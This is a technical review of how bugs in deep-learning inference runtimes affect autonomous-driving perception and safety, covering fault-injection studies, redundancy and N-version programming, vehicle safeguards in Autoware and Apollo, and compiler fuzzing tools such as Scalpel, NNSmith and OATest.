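A NaN score usually makes the decoder drop the box, which has the same effect as missing the object. A NaN coordinate with a normal score can do more damage. In the formula above, a NaN measurement gives a NaN position, and every later prediction starts from that position, so a fault in one frame becomes permanent. Whether this happens depends on how the programmer wrote the matching rule, because "below" and "above" comparisons with NaN are both false. A rule that accepts a box if the distance is below 2 metres will keep the NaN box away from the existing object, but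 a rule that rejects a box if the distance is above 2 metres will let it through.

Trackers average out random errors but not constant ones. Suppose the runtime places a stationary car 4 metres too far away, and the planner aims to stop 3 metres behind it. The planned stopping point is 1 metre past the car's rear bumper, so a vehicle braking at 2 m/s² would hit the car at 2 m/s. Sensor fusion can reduce the error. If radar reports the correct distance and the fusion program weights both sensors equally, the error falls to 2 metres and the vehicle stops 1 metre behind the car. An error proportional to distance, such as 10%, would be less dangerous because it shrinks as the vehicle gets closer.

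When the detector's runtime crashes, the tracker stops receiving new bounding boxes but may keep sending messages. TIER IV's *caret report*, a timing analysis of Autoware, shows the tracker running on its own 100-millisecond timer. A tracker that works this way can keep sending predicted objects on schedule for a while, then send empty lists, which the planner cannot distinguish from those sent when the road is empty.

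| Failure | Effect on the tracked object | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Object missing in one frame | Tracker uses its prediction | One frame |
| Object missing in every frame | No track, or the tracker deletes the old one | Until another sensor supplies the object |
| Late result | Old position, which a correct time stamp can repair | Several frames if a backlog forms |
| NaN score | Same as a missing object | As long as the NaN recurs |
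| NaN coordinate | Position may become NaN | Possibly until the tracker deletes the object |
| Constant distance error | Wrong position | Indefinitely, though fusion may reduce it |
| Crash | Predictions, then no objects | Until the process restarts |

### A three-second restart at 15 metres per second

Suppose the detector's process crashes while the vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), just as a pedestrian steps onto the road 40 metres ahead. No other sensor detects the pedestrian, and the process takes three seconds to restart. The vehicle covers 45 metres in that time. With hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², it could stop in 15² / (2 × 7), or about 16 metres. The table compares this case with one in which the detector works and two in which a watchdog, a program that raises an alarm when expected messages stop, starts the braking after one second.

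| What happens | Before braking | Braking | Total | Result for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector works, 0.2 s delay, 7 m/s² | 3 m | 16 m | 19 m | Stops 21 m short |
| Watchdog after 1 s, 7 m/s² | 15 m | 16 m | 31 m | Stops 9 m short |
| Watchdog after 1 s, 2.5 m/s² | 15 m | 45 m | 60 m | Hits at 10 m/s |
| No watchdog, restart after 3 s, 7 m/s² | 45 m | 16 m | 61 m | Hits at 15 m/s |

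One second is the default time limit in Autoware's *topic state monitor*. The deceleration of 2.5 m/s² was Autoware's emergency default in the road tests described in ismetatabay's *Test Results of the Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) Module in Real Life*. The table ignores the time the brakes take to build up. Autoware's default limit on how quickly deceleration may rise would add about 12 metres to the distance in the third row.

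A restart may also take longer than three seconds. If the saved engine is missing and the vehicle has to build a new one, perception could be out for minutes.

### What fault-injection experiments found

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt part of a working system and record what happens. The most detailed study of whole driving systems is *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois and NVIDIA. They tested NVIDIA's DriveAV in three simulated motorway scenarios and Apollo 3.0 in three urban ones. They counted a run as hazardous if the vehicle came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

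The first experiment flipped one or two random bits in the result of a single GPU instruction, in 2,400 runs of DriveAV. Of these faults, 1.9% changed the steering, throttle or brake commands without any error message, but the vehicle recovered every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang. According to the paper, backup systems should handle those cases, so the absence of hazards is weak evidence that a software crash is safe.

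The second experiment changed the outputs of the driving software directly. The 41 types of fault included removing an obstacle, doubling its distance and setting the throttle to maximum. No single-frame fault caused a hazard, even when the team corrupted the fused obstacle list. The software received fresh sensor data 7.5 times a second, and tracking, fusion and the controller's smoothing compensated for the error.

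Faults that lasted 10 to 100 frames, or about 1 to 13 seconds, did more harm. When the corrupted values were random, no run became hazardous, but Apollo's largest distance from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.70 metres. When the same output received the same wrong value in every frame, some runs became hazardous. In one, 30 consecutive frames of full throttle left the vehicle too little time to stop. A compiler bug that shifts every distance in the same direction resembles these repeated errors more than a random bit flip.

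In Apollo, 10% of the simulations with a corrupted obstacle class brought the vehicle closer to an obstacle, or further from the lane centre, than any fault-free run. DriveAV was less sensitive than Apollo to missing obstacles. Jha and colleagues attribute this to its tracker and a separate network that detects free road space, which Apollo did not have. The scenes also differed, so the extra network may not explain the whole gap.

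For the third experiment, they searched for single faults that would cause an accident. They defined the safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. They recorded a fault-free run and then used a probabilistic model of the driving software to predict how each fault in each frame would change the vehicle's motion. The search kept faults that turned a positive margin into zero or less. Simulating every combination would have taken 615 days for one Apollo scenario. The search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults, 460 of which caused hazards when the team simulated them.

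These faults clustered in 68 of 7,200 frames, fewer than 1%, typically when a pedestrian first entered the software's model of the road or when the vehicle began to brake. When a pedestrian first appears, the tracker has little or no history to use. None of the faults selected by the search corrupted the camera detector's object class, but 15% corrupted the class after the software had fused the sensors' data. An error in one sensor's network therefore seems less dangerous than the same error after fusion.

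A random fault is unlikely to hit one of those 68 frames, but a compiler bug is triggered by something in the input. If the trigger is a crowded scene, the bug will tend to appear when the vehicle most needs its detector. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from the observation that perception errors cause collisions only in critical situations. From recorded traffic on German motorways, it estimates that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ to average a million hours between collisions. Such an estimate is too optimistic if errors and critical situations tend to occur together.

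DriveFI, the tool from the 2019 study, ran in simulators with old software and only six scenarios. Newer tools focus more on lasting faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) injects sensor faults in bursts of consecutive frames, at four levels of severity. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) changes the predicted distance to the car ahead or shifts the predicted road curvature by 3%, in 360 simulations. These changes imitate attacks, but a biased inference engine would give the planner similar errors. *EMPERROR* (2024) searches for realistic detector mistakes that push a planner towards a collision. None of these tools puts a real compiler bug into the runtime, so the evidence for how such bugs affect driving still comes from imitated faults.

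### Why identical copies fail together

A second computer is a good defence against random hardware faults. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) multiplies the failure rates of two sensing systems. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

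If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the two fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in a million hours. That is a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Two computers running the same engine on the same frames share nearly all software failures. For example, if a dense scene exceeds the engine's limit on occupied LiDAR cells, the call fails and the first computer stops. The second takes over and stops on the next frame for the same reason. Restarting does not help until the traffic thins out. A silent error is worse because both computers return the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs does not reveal it.

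Vehicles that run the same software share its bugs. If 1,000 of them each drive ten hours a day and a bug's trigger occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, the fleet will encounter the bug about once a day. But one software update can fix it in every vehicle, whereas a broken chip has to be replaced.

Vehicles that build their own inference engines may end up with different kernels, which gives them some accidental protection against shared bugs. Developers can't rely on it, because nobody chose the differences for that purpose.

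### Programs written separately

The obvious remedy is N-version programming, which runs two or more programs that different people wrote for the same task. Usually there are three programs, and the system uses the majority result. Advocates of this method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities to write the same program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss their work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that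 had already passed several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs on which two or more failed. There were actually 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. A program from California failed on all 323 inputs on which one program from Virginia failed.

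Many of the shared mistakes came from difficulties in the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounding. Several forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. People who write compiler rules face similar difficulties with rounding and special cases.

Separate versions still helped. An average program failed on about 702 inputs in a million. By a rough calculation from the published counts, a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37, a 19-fold reduction. This assumes that the vote fails whenever at least two of the three programs fail on the same input. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

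Knight and Leveson studied only one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written mostly by people with less than a year of outside experience. They concluded only that the method's reliability may be lower than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that the method never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) also says that the benefit of redundancy depends on the extent to which design faults cause independent failures.

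*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, adds that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Confirming that two programs fail together only once in 100 million hours would take far more than 100 million hours of testing. Language models have now made extra versions easy to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Versions from one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

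A vehicle's redundant channels should be separated as early as possible. Two runtimes that load the same ONNX file have different kernels and graph optimisations, but they share the exporter and the network. A second network with its own training data, exporter, runtime and sensor shares much less with the first, though both may still fail on a scene that is hard to interpret.

### Safeguards on the vehicle

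The table shows which failures the common safeguards detect. The final step, a safe stop, relies on one of the other safeguards to detect the failure and raise an alarm.

| Safeguard | Crash or hang | Late result | NaN | Missing object | Constant distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and watchdog | Yes | Only long delays | No | No | No |
| Finite-value and range checks | No | No | Yes | No | Only if implausibly large |
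| Self-test with a known input | Yes | Sometimes | If the test input triggers it | If the test input triggers it | If the test input triggers it |
| Cross-check between sensors | Yes | Sometimes | If it removes or distorts an object | If another sensor covers the object | If larger than the tolerance |
| Second channel, different software | Yes | Yes | Unless both share the bug | Unless both miss it | Unless both share the error |
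| Simpler collision checker | Close obstacles only | Close obstacles only | Close obstacles only | Close obstacles only | Close obstacles only |

**Heartbeat and watchdog.** A heartbeat is a message that a healthy program sends at regular intervals. Autoware's *topic_state_monitor* can check any stream of messages in this way, and it reports an error if messages never arrive, come much too slowly or stop. By default, it warns only when the rate falls below 0.5 messages a second, so a detector that slowed from ten results a second to two would pass unless the developers set a stricter limit. The monitor also does not check how old the contents of a message are, so it would not detect a backlog in which results arrive at the normal rate but are a second old.

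The location of the check also matters, because a monitor on the tracker's output may show no fault after the detector has crashed if the tracker runs on its own timer. takam5f2 (2026) proposes removing several separate monitors, including the one for detected objects, because the planner now checks its own inputs for timeouts. That avoids duplicate checks, but another program then has to monitor the planner. An older TIER IV design for catching missed deadlines uses the same limit at every speed, although in half a second a vehicle travels 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second and 15 metres at 30.

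In Apollo, a program called Monitor checks the other modules. According to shuyingjiyu's code walk-through, *Guardian 安全守护模块* ("Guardian safety module"), another program called Guardian runs every 10 milliseconds between the controller and the vehicle. It normally passes commands through, but takes over if Monitor raises an alarm or sends no messages for 2.5 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle covers 37.5 metres in 2.5 seconds.

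**Finite-value and range checks.** A program can test every output for NaN, infinity and impossible values, such as a car 45 metres long. At the end of planning, Autoware's *Planning Validator* checks the planned path for NaN and infinite values and unreasonable curvature. In the newer version, the *Trajectory Checker* also flags a gap of more than 100 metres between neighbouring points. The check still runs when a learned planner produces the path, according to Autoware's planning documentation.

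By default, Autoware sends an invalid path to the controller unchanged and only reports the error. Developers can choose to repeat the last valid path instead, with or without a gentle stop. These checks also come too late to catch some errors in the network's output. If a NaN makes the decoder drop a pedestrian, the path will still contain only ordinary numbers and pass, so the network's raw output needs its own check.

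To test the engine, the vehicle runs a stored sensor frame through it at start-up or in gaps between frames, and compares the result with a stored answer. A 10-millisecond test once a second would take 1% of the GPU's time. The test should catch an engine that returns the same output for every image, and it can reveal a failing chip during a drive. The comparison has to allow for small differences between kernels. The test cannot find a bug that only a different input triggers, such as an unusually dense frame.

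A vehicle can catch some runtime failures by cross-checking its sensors. If radar reports an object at 30 metres and the LiDAR detector reports nothing, one of them is wrong. Combining sensors does not always provide this check, though. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, points out that in many designs each sensor covers only some elements of the surroundings. In Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a camera channel and a radar-LiDAR channel each build a complete model of the road, so the two can be compared. But if both channels ran on the same faulty runtime, they might both be wrong at the same time.

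Sensors also disagree for harmless reasons. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of safety architectures, warns that many insignificant differences between dissimilar perception systems can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but lets larger distance errors go undetected.

If a vehicle runs a second channel with different software, a disagreement between the two shows that one is wrong but not which. That is enough where a safe state is easy to reach. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. A car on a motorway has no equally safe state, so designers add a third output to compare or a rule for choosing between the two.

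Voting does not suit every decision, since three systems might suggest turning left, turning right and going straight, as Mobileye explains. Its alternative uses a primary system, a guardian that judges whether the primary's answer is valid, and a fallback that the vehicle follows if the guardian says no. If each fails with probability ε, and independently, at least two must fail before the result is wrong:

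- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: about ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong: about ε².
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong: about ε².

For ε = 0.001 the total is about 0.000003. Mobileye states that this result assumes independent failures, and a runtime bug shared between channels violates that assumption. The company's earlier paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), assumes only approximate independence in its argument about voting between subsystems. Given the results of the 1986 experiment, even approximate independence needs evidence for each pair of channels.

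*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes another design, which combines several perception networks with a conventional perception path that uses no AI. A voter compares the networks and excludes one that disagrees with the others. If the AI path as a whole is unreliable, a switch hands over to the conventional path. Perhaps the main advantage of that path against the bugs discussed here is that it does not use the deep-learning runtime.

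**A simpler collision checker.** A small program can check for obstacles directly in the path without any neural network. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* can take the raw LiDAR points, keep those near the vehicle's predicted path and group them into clusters. By default it ignores clusters with fewer than ten points or no point above 10 centimetres. It requests an emergency stop if the nearest obstacle is closer than a safe distance. For a stationary obstacle this is:

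d = v × t + v² / (2a) + offset

The defaults are a response time t of 1 second, a deceleration a of 3 m/s² and an offset of 2 metres. At 15 metres per second the safe distance is 15 + 37.5 + 2 = 54.5 metres. But by default the checker looks only 1.5 seconds ahead, or 22.5 metres at that speed. Even if the vehicle braked at once at 3 m/s², it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 9.5 metres per second.

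The checker was hard to tune in road tests on a university campus. ismetatabay reports that the team switched off the planner's own obstacle stops, so only the checker could stop the vehicle, and drove at a soft obstacle. With the original defaults, the vehicle hit it at 10 km/h. A longer look-ahead and stronger braking eventually allowed it to stop from 30 km/h. With similar settings in ordinary driving, it braked unnecessarily at 13 km/h behind another vehicle. With settings that avoided this false alarm, it again hit the obstacle at 30 km/h. Autoware later changed its defaults, and with the new ones the vehicle stopped from 20 km/h but not from 30.

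The autonomous_emergency_braking module is usually off by default, according to a reply to felixf4xu's question *How to simulate the AEB function from autonomous_emergency_braking package*. It depends on the LiDAR and on the computer that runs it, so it helps against a faulty inference engine but not against a power failure.

Some checkers examine the planned path instead of the raw points. In simulation, *SafetyNet* (2021) reduced a learned planner's collisions by 95% with a rule-based layer that replaced unsafe paths, but overly passive driving increased by 29.5%. The layer compares the path with the predicted positions of detected objects, so it cannot protect a pedestrian the detector has missed.

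When a check raises an alarm, the vehicle carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping. Autoware's *Diagnostics* describes a tree-like graph that collects the alarms, so an error in one camera also marks the functions that depend on it. A handler then chooses among the manoeuvres described in Autoware's *Fail-safe*, which are a comfortable stop, an emergency stop and pulling over to the roadside. The standard configuration does not use pulling over, so a vehicle with a failed detector stops in its lane. The vehicle may change from a comfortable stop to an emergency stop but not back. According to Autoware's *mrm handler*, the handler makes an emergency stop if it receives no information for half a second about which driving modes are available.

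Autoware's handler has a setting that holds the emergency state, but it is off by default, so the handler can return to normal driving once the fault clears. A detector that keeps crashing and restarting could therefore make the vehicle brake and resume repeatedly.

Apollo's Guardian sets the throttle to zero and brakes at 25%, or at 50% if Monitor signals an emergency stop. It was also meant to brake harder when ultrasonic sensors detected a nearby object, but shuyingjiyu notes that temporary code ignores those sensors. Guardian also straightens the steering. On a bend with a 100-metre radius, a car that goes straight for 30 metres ends up about 4.5 metres off its path, which is more than the width of a lane.

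## Testing runtimes by comparing them with the training framework

Safeguards on a vehicle act only after a runtime has failed. Developers can look for bugs earlier by running the same network and input through the runtime and the training framework and checking whether the results agree. This method, called differential testing, uses the training framework's results as the correct answers, so nobody has to write them in advance and a program can run thousands of tests unattended. When the program also generates the networks, the method is a kind of fuzzing, which means testing software with large numbers of generated inputs.

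A typical tool repeats these steps:

1. Generate a network and an input for it.
2. Run the network in the training framework. Discard it if it fails there, since the network itself is then probably at fault.
3. Convert the network, build an engine and run the engine on the same input.
4. Compare the status. If the build fails or the engine crashes, record a crash.
5. Compare the output tensors. If only one of them contains NaN, record a NaN bug. If the numbers differ by more than a set tolerance, record an inconsistency.
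6. Group the records that seem to share a cause, keep one from each group and report it to the software's developers.

When a runtime and the training framework disagree, the fault may lie in the exporter or in the training framework itself. Liu and colleagues' tool NNSmith compares compilers with PyTorch. When a network's results disagree, they build it again with optimisation switched off. If the two builds give different results, the optimiser is at fault. *Muffin* (2022) describes a tool for testing training frameworks that runs each network in three libraries, TensorFlow, Theano and CNTK, and suspects the one whose result differs from the other two.

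Agreement does not prove that both programs are right. PaddlePaddle and PaddleInference come from the same project, and if they share a faulty function, both will return the same wrong answer.

### Generating networks that run

A network of randomly chosen operators rarely runs, because each operator accepts only certain tensor shapes. For example, adding two tensors usually requires that they have the same shape. If both have five dimensions, each with a random length from 1 to 5, their shapes match on average once in 5⁵ = 3,125 attempts.

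LEMON (2020) avoids mismatched tensor shapes by starting from trained networks and changing them only with operators that preserve the tensor's shape, which rules out many convolutions. Muffin builds networks from scratch, layer by layer, and inserts a reshape wherever two shapes do not match. Its first 300 networks exposed 39 bugs, 35 of them in Theano and CNTK. Gandalf combines a grammar for valid networks with a deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning method that learns which choices lead to higher rewards.

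Inserted operators can hide bugs because they separate operators that a compiler would otherwise merge or rearrange together. Liu and colleagues give an example in which an extra slice, added only to make two shapes fit, would have hidden a real layout bug in TVM.

NNSmith instead describes each operator's requirements as equations and inequalities and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. By default, the solver tends to set every free length to 1, the smallest value allowed, and many shape bugs do not appear at that size. NNSmith therefore draws a random range for each value, such as 2 to 3, 4 to 7 or 64 and above, and adds it to the constraints.

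Isra, the tool in *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, chooses values in an order that always leaves a valid choice for the next one. For an operator that joins two tensors along one dimension, it might first fix one tensor as 4×3×2, then choose the second dimension for the join. The other tensor must then be 4×n×2, where n can be any size.

A network that produces NaN or infinity internally can cause a false alarm, because two correct programs may treat such values differently. With random weights, 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operator networks produced NaN or infinity somewhere. The final output can still look normal. An argmax operator, for example, returns the position of the largest value, so its output is an ordinary integer even if one of the values is NaN. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 41% of the bug reports from an earlier generation of tools could be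 false alarms of this kind.

NNSmith repairs a network's inputs and weights before testing. If a square root receives −0.3, the tool treats 0.3 as an error to reduce, calculates how each input and weight affects it, and adjusts them step by step until every operator receives values in its valid range. This succeeded for 98% of networks and took about 3.5 milliseconds for a 10-operator network, compared with 83 milliseconds to generate the network.

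### Setting the tolerance

For two outputs a and b of the same shape, several tools compute the largest difference between matching elements,

d = max |aᵢ − bᵢ|

and record an inconsistency if d exceeds a tolerance ε. ThermalGuardian used the average difference instead, which can hide a single lost detection.

If the tolerance ε is too low, ordinary rounding causes false alarms that somebody has to investigate. If it is too high, real errors pass. A single value can be too low for some of a detector's outputs and too high for others, because they have different units. Zou and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for Scalpel. With that value, a pedestrian's score that falls from 0.35 to 0.26 passes the test, even though a decoder with a threshold of 0.3 discards the box. A box turned by 0.09 radians, about five degrees, also passes. But a correct FP16 engine fails when it stores the pixel coordinate 600.2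 as 600.0, because FP16 numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 0.5 apart.

A relative tolerance scales with the size of the numbers. Isra uses 10%, deliberately wide to avoid false alarms, and its evaluation found none caused by rounding. At 10%, though, the output could place a car 98 metres away instead of 90 without counting as an error. Relative differences also become meaningless near zero, where 0.00001 and 0.00002 differ by a factor of two, so Feng and colleagues combine their relative limit with an absolute one.

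Whatever the rule, the operators between the fault and the output affect what the test can detect. Max-pooling can hide an error because it keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values and discards the rest. Other operators magnify errors. Feng and colleagues found that PyTorch's compiler loses precision when it adds y to e^y for y near −0.57, where the two terms cancel. The error is tiny until a later operator divides by the sum. Their test needs at least 10,000 random input elements, because a smaller tensor is unlikely to contain one close enough to −0.57 to expose the error.

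Muffin compares results layer by layer instead of only at the network's output. It flags a layer if that layer's largest difference exceeds 0.15 while the differences in the layers feeding it are all below 0.00001. This identifies the faulty layer, but it misses errors that grow gradually over several layers, because they never meet both conditions. The approach also works poorly on TensorRT, because reading intermediate values can change the engine and remove the bug.

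Fuzzers have to apply the same rule to every network they generate, because nobody knows what the outputs of an invented network mean. The developers of a real detector know what each output means, so they can set a separate limit on how much each one may differ between the runtime and the training framework.

### Scalpel's assembled networks

A driving network may take several camera images or a LiDAR point cloud and return classes, boxes and intermediate features as separate tensors. Zou and colleagues argue that existing tools generate networks with one input and one output, which Apollo and Autoware cannot run. Scalpel assembles its test networks from parts of real ones:

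- A backbone extracts features from the input through a stack of repeated blocks.
- A neck combines features from different kinds of data.
- A head produces the outputs, often with parallel branches for class and position.

The researchers collected these components from all the networks deployed in Apollo and Autoware and kept a separate repository for each system. For every test, Scalpel starts from a sketch of how the components connect in a network that uses cameras, LiDAR, or both. The camera sketch contains a backbone and a head. The LiDAR sketch adds a neck and a step that sorts points into columns. The sketch for both sensors contains all three components, but the LiDAR points enter only in post-processing. This is a weaker test of sensor fusion than one would expect from a tool meant to handle several kinds of data.

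Scalpel picks each component at random, with a probability proportional to its weight w:

p = w / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

All weights start at 1. After each test, Scalpel adds to the relevant weight the change in the network's "effectiveness" from the version before mutation. For an inconsistency, effectiveness is the largest difference between the two outputs. For a crash or NaN, it is the mean of the input data, as in ThermalGuardian. If five backbones each have a weight of 1, each has a 20% chance of being chosen. If one of them then exposes a difference of 3, its weight rises to 4 and its chance to 4/8, or 50%. A difference of 400 in a pixel coordinate would raise its chance to 99%. A weight can also fall below zero, for example when a mutation removes a large difference, and the paper does not explain how Scalpel handles this.

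Scalpel mutates only the backbone, because changes to a neck or head would usually make the network fail in the vehicle's software. It treats a block as a graph, picks a start and an end point, and replaces the operator between them with another. It updates the operators' own weights in the same way. It repeats this until the block is a connected graph without loops, then makes the same change in every identical block.

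Finally, Scalpel joins the components. Each component must output the same number of tensors as the next one accepts, with matching channel counts. For example, if a backbone returns three tensors with 64, 128 and 256 channels, the neck must accept three tensors with those channel counts. A component that helped expose a bug goes back into the repository for later rounds.

The inputs are camera images and LiDAR data from the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. Scalpel runs each network in the training framework first and drops any network that crashes there. If the runtime then crashes, the tool checks that the log contains the name of one of the runtime's functions, groups logs whose text similarity is above 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, and keeps one per group. Two researchers determined the causes, and asked the software's developers when the two disagreed.

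### What Scalpel found

Zou and colleagues ran Scalpel, LEMON, Muffin and Gandalf for six hours each on a workstation with an RTX 4090D graphics card. They compared PaddleInference 2.6.2 in Apollo 9.0 with PaddlePaddle 2.6.2. A network is "valid" unless it crashes in Apollo because the network itself is unsuitable.

| Tool | Networks generated | Valid | Share valid | Crashes | NaN and inconsistency bugs |
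|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | 588 | 512 | 87.1% | 16 | 22 |
| LEMON | 338 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Muffin | 452 | 12 | 2.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Gandalf | 583 | 18 | 3.1% | 3 | 0 |

Scalpel also found every bug that the other tools found. The researchers then tested TensorRT 8.5.3 in Autoware, where all of Scalpel's networks were valid, and recorded nine crashes and 16 NaN and inconsistency bugs. The next table lists the causes of the crashes.

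| Cause of crash | PaddleInference in Apollo | TensorRT in Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty memory allocation or optimisation | 4 | 1 |
| Function not implemented | 4 | 2 |
| Not enough memory | 3 | 5 |
| Incompatible argument | 3 | 1 |
| Mismatched software versions | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 9 |

In one of the optimisation failures, PaddleInference discarded data as unused, although a later step needed it. The two version mismatches occurred with combinations that the official documentation lists as supported.

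Zou and colleagues attribute ten of the NaN and inconsistency bugs in PaddleInference to different implementations of the same operator, such as PaddleInference's own way of padding a convolution. They attribute another nine to precision errors, including the handling of the BF16 format and defects in quantisation, and three to random variation. They give no causes for the 16 such bugs in TensorRT.

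### How far to trust the counts

Zou and colleagues report 21 NaN and inconsistency bugs in the abstract but 22 in the results table. The counts for the three causes also add up to 22, although the paper presents them as shares of 21. The researchers probably found 22, because the reported average of 568 seconds per bug fits 38 bugs in six hours, which is 16 crashes plus 22 others.

A more serious problem is that Scalpel can count one fault as several bugs. It counts two crashes with similar logs as one bug, but an inconsistency has no log, so it treats every different network that produces one as a new bug. If PaddleInference pads one type of convolution wrongly, ten backbones containing that convolution count as ten bugs. The weights make this more likely because they steer the tool back to components that have already produced large differences. With all weights switched off, the tool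 found five crashes but only two NaN and inconsistency bugs. The weights may have helped it find new faults or led it repeatedly to the same few.

Duplicate reports are common in this kind of testing. Feng and colleagues ran 10,000 programs from NeuRI, another generator, through each of three compilers. In each compiler, a single defect caused between 65% and 99% of the crash reports. In TVM, four defects caused all 127 reports. Scalpel's 22 inconsistent networks could come from a similarly small number of faults.

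Developers have confirmed ten of the 16 crashes in PaddleInference. Zou and colleagues also reported the other bugs, but they mention no confirmed inconsistency and no confirmed bug in TensorRT. They explain that developers struggle to trace an inconsistency to a component because it shows up only in the final output. The explanation is fair, but these results still lack confirmation from outside the team.

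The three cases of random variation are especially doubtful. The researchers suspect that the unstable environment of a driving system caused the variation, but the tests ran on a desktop computer. If an engine's output changes from one run to the next, testers should first compare its outputs across repeated runs, because otherwise they cannot distinguish a wrong output from an unstable one.

The memory crashes are also weaker evidence about vehicles because the tests ran on a desktop GPU, while a vehicle has a different amount of memory and shares it among several networks. The tests also cannot reveal faults specific to automotive chips. TensorRT 8.5.3 is an old release, and NVIDIA has since released version 11. Zou and colleagues also list it with CUDA 12.4, the same unsupported pairing as in the ThermalGuardian tests.

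Many of the crashes would probably never happen in a vehicle on the road. Nine of the 16 crashes in PaddleInference come from missing functions, incompatible arguments or mismatched versions, and such errors normally appear when a developer builds the engine or first loads it. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ignores any crash with a message like "unsupported", because it usually indicates a missing feature and not a bug. This rule would reduce Scalpel's 16 crashes to about 12.

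The comparison with the other tools also favors Scalpel. LEMON, Muffin and Gandalf target training frameworks, and nearly all their networks failed because Apollo could not use them. The same networks might have exposed bugs in PaddleInference if the researchers had run them outside Apollo. The researchers did not compare Scalpel with NNSmith, which had already found bugs in TensorRT and can generate networks with several inputs and outputs. Scalpel's claimed 100% operator coverage may also be based on a short list of operators. Muffin's 60.71% and Gandalf's 35.71% correspond to 17 and 10 operators out of 28, whereas NNSmith has specifications for 73.

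The paper also reports only one run per tool, although the choice of networks is partly random. It mentions thousands of rounds, but its table lists 588 networks. Zou and colleagues found no new bugs in the last hour and take this as a sign that the search had converged, but it could equally mean that the weights had narrowed the search.

Even so, ten confirmed crashes are good evidence that PaddleInference had defects its own tests missed, and that networks resembling those in a vehicle can expose them. The version without weights still found more bugs in total than Muffin or Gandalf, so assembling networks from real components seems to help by itself. The 22 inconsistencies show that PaddleInference can return clearly different numbers from PaddlePaddle on real driving data, but it is not clear from them how many faults are responsible or whether Apollo's own networks are affected.

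### Fuzzing general compilers

Researchers have tested general deep-learning compilers for longer and counted the bugs more strictly. NNSmith, by Liu and colleagues, found 72 bugs in seven months: 40 in TVM, 12 in ONNX Runtime, ten in TensorRT and ten in PyTorch's exporter. Of these, 55 caused crashes and 17 caused wrong results. The team counted one bug for each independent fix, except in TensorRT, where they counted reports because its code is closed. They estimate that LEMON's method could have triggered at most 17 of the 72.

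The testing tool Isra compares compilers with each other, so it needs no training framework as a reference. It found 33 bugs in three compilers. Of these, 24 were previously unknown, and developers confirmed 19 of those. Eleven of the 33 were in a commercial compiler from Sophgo, a chip maker. One Sophgo bug overwrote the input of a cosine operator, which made it return wrong values. Another stopped any network that averaged a tensor with itself.

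Random networks seldom contain the exact pattern of operators that triggers an optimisation. Shen and colleagues took these patterns from the compilers' own test suites, which contain at least one example for every optimisation. Their tool, OATest, extracted 942 patterns for TVM and 2,116 for ONNX Runtime and inserted them into networks generated by NNSmith. Simply inserting a pattern produced a valid network only 5% of the time, because the pattern's inputs were missing. OATest connects these inputs to existing tensors of a suitable shape, or adds padding, cropping and reshaping steps if there are none.

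OATest found 56 bugs in two weeks of testing per compiler, of which developers confirmed 42 and fixed 24. In a separate comparison with five 12-hour runs per compiler, OATest found 42 bugs and NNSmith found five. NNSmith may have found so few partly because developers had already fixed many of the bugs it found earlier.

OATest records an inconsistency if two results differ by more than 0.001, the tolerance in TVM's official tests. For each inconsistency, it searches for the smallest set of optimisations that still produces it. If two inconsistencies need the same set, OATest counts them as one bug. Scalpel does not check its inconsistencies this way, although PaddleInference's separate passes would allow it.

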